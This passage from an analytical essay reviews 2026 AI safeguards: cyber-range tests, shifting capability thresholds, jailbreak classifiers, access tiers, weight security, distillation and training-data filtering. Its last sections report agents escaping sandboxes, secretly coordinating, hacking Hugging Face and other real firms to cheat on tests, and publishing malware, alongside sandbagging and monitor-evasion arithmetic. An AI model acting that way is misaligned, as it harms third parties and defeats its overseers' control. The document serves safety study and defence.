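By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the April version had failed to complete. AISI had already warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

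AISI's next step was Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build and represents a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its machines. AISI chose not to plant a way in. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

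On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. (If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than one in twenty.) GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

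The caveats are substantial. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for a threshold test because the point is to learn what someone who got round them could do. More importantly, no security team was watching, so the test gives no evidence that a model could stay hidden on a live network. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, which meant fewer ways in but also less to get through.

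On the other hand, the results may understate what AI can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of them as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget or a human guide could well improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Overall, the test is strong evidence that AI can move through an unwatched network, but much weaker evidence that it can complete an attack on a well-defended one.

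OpenAI's ratings have risen at a similar pace. In April 2025 it rated its o3 model below High in all three areas it tracks. It first rated a model High in hacking in February 2026, and it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical by 1 September, three months before AISI published its result.

These dates are awkward for any scheme in which a developer starts building safeguards once a model has crossed the line. Suppose that the ability in question doubles every *d* months, that tests are *T* months apart, and that safeguards take *L* months to install. To be ready in time, the developer has to start when its models are below the dangerous level by a factor of

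2^((T + L)/d)

AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time fell from eight months to under five by February. If task length doubles every five months, tests run every three months and safeguards take six months to build, task length could grow by a factor of about 3.5 before the safeguards are ready. So if a 20-hour attack is the danger level, work should begin when models can manage attacks of just under six hours. If building takes twenty months, as long as Anthropic had between its first policy and its first upgrade of protections, the factor is about 24 and work should begin at 50 minutes. Task length is a crude measure of danger, but the calculation shows that the right trigger depends as much on how fast people can build safeguards as on what the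 model can do. AISI's failed forecast is a reason to use an even larger factor.

OpenAI avoided the worst of this problem by acting on suspicion. In August, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and began strengthening its safeguards. It had no detailed plan to follow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI needed only a few weeks of delay to judge Astra safe to release, partly because it was adding to protections it had been building since February. An ability that called for an entirely new kind of safeguard would probably have caused a longer delay.

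Some abilities also call for safeguards before release. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* discloses an incident of the institute's own, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly extends the company's concern to every stage of training. Past a certain level of ability, testers need safeguards in place before they can safely check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

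### Tests that give the wrong answer

A failed attempt does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have drawn it out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or keeping the best of several answers. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. AISI found that raising limits on computing power also changed which tasks its agents could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

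Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's benchmark, but it did much worse in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used problems on real software and hardware. There it solved 63% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A safeguard threshold tied to a score on either test would therefore mostly reflect the choice of test. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Irregular's hard problems than on its medium ones, which suggests that the designers' difficulty ratings don't match what is difficult for a model.

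Scores can also be too high, for example because the answers leaked or the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests. Overestimating an ability is usually safer than underestimating it, since it leads to safeguards that aren't needed yet, but too many false alarms would make developers less willing to act on real warnings.

A model that recognises it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score would still prove that the model had the ability, but a low score would no longer prove much. This undermines safety cases based on inability, which are the easiest kind. In one experiment, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred the identity of one of the people operating it, and pieced together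 a timeline of some of AISI's research, though this does not show that it would have behaved differently as a result. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and OpenAI lists it as a research subject but has set no threshold for it.

### Definitions that would not hold still

Some thresholds fail before anyone runs a test because nobody can tell what would count as crossing them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company added in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two parts, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. By February 2026 the company was saying that the first part was hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

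Later that month Anthropic rewrote the threshold around a doubled pace of progress, but the wording could also have meant doubled productivity for researchers, a reading the company ruled out in April. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI assistance then doubled it back to its earlier level, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration and a steady rate is no sign of one.

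That is a sensible way to detect a runaway acceleration, but it measures a model's abilities poorly. The shortage in the example doesn't reduce the models' ability to do research or sabotage. Progress would jump once the shortage ended, and the threshold would trigger only when the acceleration had arrived or was clearly visible. Another test in the policy concerns ability directly but sets a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

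Not every revision has loosened the policy, and never correcting a bad definition would be worse. But repeated changes make the threshold less useful as an advance commitment, particularly since a developer has reasons to prefer an interpretation under which its model has not crossed it. Reversing the burden of proof helps more than improving the wording. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for a positive argument that a model is well short of a threshold, rather than a pass on predetermined tests. When that argument became hard to make for Opus 4.6, the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks even though it had not declared the threshold crossed.

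### Harms with no threshold

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria keep the list short enough to act on. But requiring a harm to be measurable excludes some dangers that may be serious, because the science is too young to measure them. OpenAI's research areas without thresholds include the ability of models to copy themselves and to undermine safeguards. These abilities would be among the most important if a model acted against its developer. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the rewritten framework on these grounds in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the company had downgraded or excluded key risks.

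The last criterion can also exclude harms that build up slowly. For example, AI systems could gradually make a population easier to manipulate without any single model causing severe and immediate harm. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI addresses persuasion through its rules on model behavior and political campaigning.

Anthropic's gap is the most surprising. Its policy has no threshold for hacking, even though its model was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 2026. The company has other rules for harms outside the policy, so its models may still have protection against misuse by hackers. But Anthropic has not committed in this policy to strengthening that protection once its models reach a certain level of hacking ability.

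## Preventing misuse, theft and copying of a dangerous model

Anthropic built its strictest filters largely to keep hackers from using its models, even though it had no threshold for hacking. To prevent misuse, a developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, check who its users are, pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, and give the full model only to people it has vetted. Nearly all of these safeguards fail if someone else gets the weights, because people can then use the model without going through the developer.

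### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training takes the least compute to run of these safeguards. The developer rewards the model during training for declining dangerous requests, and a refusal then takes no more compute than an ordinary answer. But it is weak against anyone who tries hard to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with only refusal training refused just 14% of a set of new jailbreaks.

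Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions, and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to them, while a universal one in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

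Sharma and colleagues tried to stop universal jailbreaks with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. They first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is blocked. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, added known styles of jailbreak, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier screens the question. The other estimates, after each word or piece of a word the main model writes, whether the whole answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution and retrains the classifiers without changing the main model.

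Sharma and colleagues first tested the prototype in a contest, inviting 405 people and offering prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team trained a second version that refused far fewer and still stopped over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test. Anthropic reports that a later contest produced one universal jailbreak.

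*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save money, it works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier, and the final score gives the probe and the classifier roughly equal weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of cascade back to 2001 work on recognising objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded most of the easy cases.

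| | Original (2025) | Latest (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks stopped in automated tests | Over 95% | About 98.6%, using only an early form of the first stage |
| Serious weaknesses found by human attackers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | 3.5% of the older design's added cost |

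The automated tests used different sets of jailbreaks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The 13 weaknesses come from Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design. A serious weakness here is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

The fall in cost is large enough to matter commercially. If the older design still added 23.7%, the new one would add less than 1%. The rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% came before the new design.

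The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak usually makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. They were worried by the gap between the two results, since it suggests that a cleverer attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

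### The price of a wide margin

A classifier needs a cutoff somewhere between clearly harmless requests and clearly harmful ones. Anthropic sets it well within the harmless range, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the gap between the cutoff and real danger a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the cutoff, so with a wide enough margin they reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway. The margin also burdens ordinary users whose reasonable requests fall within it.

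Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic gave it classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected some users much more than others, because at launch Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology.

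Biology is difficult to filter because the same work can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. By August, it had cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Most everyday health and classroom questions now got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted.

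Anthropic started with such a broad filter because a precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The crude filter let everyone outside biology use the model at once. Even in a takeoff that leaves only a year or two, a developer can therefore install some protection quickly and accept more false alarms until it has built something better. But the false alarms do give the developer a reason to narrow the filter early.

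Blocked requests have fallen since then partly because the filter has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and partly because the developer has decided to allow more. Claude Fable 5.1 interrupted programmers over hacking concerns about 60% less often than Fable 5 had, partly because, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains, the company began letting all users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Fable 5.2 cut blocks by a further 55% or so across all subjects, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers its safeguards as robust as before, but this can't be checked from the number of blocked requests, which would also fall if the filter missed more harmful ones.

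Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is better for users than refusing it, but the weaker model must be safe enough to answer it. Fable 5.2 still passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models. As models improve, this fallback will look worse to legitimate users, and the developer will be tempted to upgrade it.

### Accounts, patterns and bounties

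Even with a good classifier, a developer can't decide whom to ban from a single flagged request. Suppose one request in a million is a real attempt to make a weapon. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic will flag 500 requests in every million, at most one of which is a real attempt. Banning 500 people to stop one would be unreasonable, so the developer has to look for patterns over many requests before it acts against an account.

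Finding such patterns requires keeping records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Many of those customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their traffic, and some work in industries whose rules require this. As a compromise, Anthropic developed a system that runs the same automated monitoring on records held in the customer's own storage. It was still in private testing in November. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. This protects privacy, but the first person to look at a suspicious record may be a colleague of the suspect.

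Bans work best against people who can't easily get another account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it found Chinese AI laboratories getting access through resellers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that three companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Stricter identity checks would raise the cost of each fake account, but would also put off honest customers.

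A developer can make a safeguard harder to evade by hiding when it is triggered. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 launched with a measure that made the model less useful when it detected someone building a competing frontier AI and, unlike the other filters, did not notify the user. Hiding the limit denies attackers the feedback they need to get round it, but it also means honest users can't tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic retreated after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A developer that depends on customers' trust probably can't use this kind of safeguard for long.

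Developers also pay outsiders to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if a universal jailbreak took 3,000 hours to find on average, 1,000 hours of searching would miss it about 72% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test, and Anthropic accepts that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can notice and fix them before anyone uses them widely. A bounty also relies on the finder preferring the prize to what a criminal buyer would pay.

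A report of a flaw in a model's safeguards is only useful if people can agree on how serious the flaw is. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model because of a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it withdrew the model from everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce everything the jailbreak had drawn out of Fable 5. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms in routine programming.

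Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

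A filter broad enough to stop attackers also stops the people who defend against them, so developers can check who users are and relax the filter for those who pass. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. They have the same price and differ only in their safeguards.

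Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 and blocked security requests go to Opus 4.8. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences. Approval lifts only the restrictions that hinder work in the applicant's field, so a drug researcher can use the model for molecular design but not to write exploits.

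Companies that subscribe to Claude's enterprise version have an intermediate option. Without joining a verification programme, they can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. They get the stronger model's help with this narrow task but can't ask it for whatever they like.

Access tiers make the public filter easier to defend, since a specialist whom it blocks can apply for a less restricted tier. They also make safety depend more on who is using the model and less on what the prompt contains. A thief might steal a vetted user's login, a vetted organisation might employ someone with bad intentions, or an applicant might lie. Suppose that 200 organisations have access and each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting the wrong person in. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so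 within the year is about 63%. Monitoring can still catch that person, and closing an account is easier than recovering a stolen model. But the probability rises as a programme admits more organisations, and developers are under pressure to expand these programmes.

Vetting also takes time and lets whoever does it decide who gets access. Anthropic developed its life sciences programme with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations. A hospital laboratory outside the US faced the same filters as the public, however good its reasons for needing fewer restrictions.

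### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release applies the same idea over time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to about 50 organisations that defend or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. By early June the programme had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, and on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. The defenders therefore had about two months to find and repair flaws before the general release, and Anthropic used that time to strengthen the filters for it.

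Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought this was too narrow. He told Help Net Security (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026) that a capability hardly helps the industry as a whole when only 200 organisations have it. His objection is fair for the many firms with their own private code, but less convincing for widely used software, where one repair protects everyone who installs it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work on Firefox with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

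Yet Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 could discover in the same kind of search. Code that defenders have cleaned with one model still contains flaws that the next model can find, so defenders need a new head start with each generation. The developer doesn't entirely control how long a head start lasts, because it ends when a rival sells the same ability to anyone or when an open-weight model catches up, usually within months. Head starts also work better against hacking than against biological threats. Engineers can repair a program in days, but early access to a model does not give anyone an equally quick way to protect a population from a new pathogen.

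### Keeping the weights

Whoever copies the weights gets the model without the classifiers, the account checks or the tiers. The copy keeps its refusal training, but whoever holds it can train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy, whereas Anthropic needed about two weeks to fix the vulnerability that Amazon found.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on protecting weights. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

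| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
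| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. At level 4, unlike level 3, the attacker is a state, which can intercept communications, put legal pressure on people and recruit staff inside the company. Level 5 assumes an attacker with expertise years ahead of anything public, and no developer could reach it when RAND published the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to specify what a data centre would need. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, one of the RAND report's authors calls for a national effort to reach that level.

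That essay also points out that AI will strengthen weaker attackers. This makes the last column of the table less reliable, because RAND measured attacks in human labour. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap takeover of an unguarded test network suggests that a fixed set of defences will stop a narrower range of attackers as models improve, and that a developer may have to keep strengthening its defences just to stay at the same level. The takeover does not show that a criminal could now beat level 3 defences.

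Practice can fall short of these standards. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

### What ASL-3 covers

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections that Anthropic first switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For misuse, Anthropic lists classifiers at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, and continuous monitoring of attackers' activity. The misuse part of ASL-3 targets chemical and biological weapons, so it does not by itself require a filter for hacking.

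The security measures include many controls against theft. For example, two people must approve sensitive access, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit works because the weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to take a terabyte, which gives the defenders time to notice.

As Anthropic defined it in 2025, ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that target many organisations broadly. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic in particular. The company also excluded sophisticated insiders in the month the standard took effect, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that handle weights or can request it. On a rough comparison, ASL-3 is close to RAND's level 3 against outsiders but falls short of it against insiders.

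Anthropic agrees that more dangerous models need stronger security. Its policy recommends roughly level 4 security for models that could replace a leading weapons scientist or automate AI research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses for models that cross the weapons threshold, and "moonshot" research into security for those that cross the research threshold. The difference between what it recommends and what it promises may already matter, since Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed the research threshold.

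The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on all developers together, and a developer that paused until it had strong protections would leave the work to those with the weakest protections. How much security a developer needs also depends on what others do. If credible rules bound all the strongest potential thieves, they would no longer have to treat one another as threats.

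This argument applies better to pauses than to security. A pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, but strong security protects the company's own weights whatever its rivals do. The argument does work when several developers have equally dangerous models, because a thief will then steal the least protected one. It works poorly for a developer with a clear lead, whose model is worth stealing because no other model matches it. Anthropic, for example, said in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The practical objection remains that level 4 would be slow and costly to build and would get in researchers' way, and that a company shouldn't promise what it may be unable to deliver.

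### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of a model without breaking into anything, by using distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student picks up the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but distilling someone else's usually breaks the terms of service. It also creates a safety problem, because the student has none of the filters around the teacher. If the teacher's classifiers blocked every answer about weapons, the student would not learn those answers directly, but it could still acquire the general skill in science or programming that makes a model dangerous when someone asks it a harmful question.

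The three Chinese companies in Anthropic's account, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this on a large scale. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The defences against distillation resemble those against other misuse. Classifiers screen requests for patterns of mass collection and divert those that match to a weaker model. Anthropic has also blocked a known way of extracting the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The block applied first to new accounts and then to everyone who connects to the model directly. By Anthropic's own measurements, the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At those rates, a campaign as big as the three companies' would still yield between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges.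 Whether that is enough to copy a dangerous ability depends on the ability, and a distiller can get more data by collecting for longer. No technical defence can stop distillation completely, because a model's useful answers can be used as training data.

Knowledge of how to build the model can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to research know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. A company can lock up the weights, which are one large file, but a valuable training method is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation. A rival who learns the method still needs chips and data, but can then train a model that the original developer never had any control over.

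### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Some researchers have therefore looked for protections that would survive theft or deliberate release. The most promising so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This is meant to prevent the model from learning the material at all, whereas refusal training teaches it not to use what it has learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models as someone with the weights could, by training them further on dangerous biology. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million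 tokens of text. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

Anthropic reported a weaker result the same year. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by about a third, with little effect on its harmless abilities.

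These are good results for small models, but O'Brien and colleagues also found a basic weakness in the method. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with the weights can supply textbooks, so the filter protects only to the extent that the attacker lacks the right documents. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns teams that have plenty of documents but lack an expert's judgement.

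More capable models may also work out things they were not taught. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This suggests that general reasoning can replace specialised training on a problem close to the dangerous ones. The Mythos-class models had not undergone this kind of filtering, though, so the result doesn't show that filtering would fail. Hacking looks even harder to filter out, because it draws on the same knowledge of software that a model needs to program well.

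A developer can also hold an ability back during training without deleting the underlying knowledge. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI research, such as designing better language model architectures. Its performance on those skills stayed roughly level with that of the smaller Opus 5.5, while its general programming ability did not decline. This is the most direct evidence from 2026 that a developer can restrain one ability of a frontier model while the others grow. It is little evidence of protection against theft, because someone with the weights could resume the training that Anthropic held back. O'Brien and colleagues tested their small models against that kind of attack, but a frontier model would have to withstand it from an opponent with far more chips.

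## Limiting harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes

A model can do serious harm that no user asked for. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself using software tools, might break into someone's server because that is the quickest way to get an answer. Shah and colleagues call harm misuse if a user told the system to cause it, and misalignment if the system knowingly caused it against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model picked up in training. Filters on users' requests do little against misalignment, because the request that leads to the harm may be innocent.

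A developer whose model is not fully aligned can still limit the damage it does. The model acts only through the accounts, tools and network connections that people give it. Its commands run on computers that the developer can monitor, and many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Its abilities are also uneven, so a plan that needs many different skills is likely to fail somewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 built and published working malware, but took the date on its computers, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged.

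How much protection a monitor gives depends partly on how many harmful steps the model needs to take. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each harmful step, independently of the others. A model that needs twenty steps goes unnoticed about 1% of the time, but one that needs only three goes unnoticed 51% of the time. A poor monitor can therefore be adequate against a clumsy model that needs many steps and nearly useless against a skilled one that needs few. Real monitors probably do worse, because a monitor that misses a trick once is likely to miss it again.

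### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off many of the safeguards they use with their public models, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the most serious. It happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving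 notes for one another in Artifactory and found a way to send internet requests through it. In early July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the people in charge of the response did not know that agents had been using it to exchange notes.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Agents used these and some previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, take a limited amount of private data and obtain credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents did not affect OpenAI's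 customer data or products.

The agents did all this to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents already had the right flag, which they could work out from public code, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

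*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that they had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Other agents read the messages and declined to join in, saying the attack was unethical.

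OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

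| Model | What it did | Harm | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malware on a public registry of software packages | The malware ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials it stole from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
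| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its own | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) put the company's total at four cases by the end of September.

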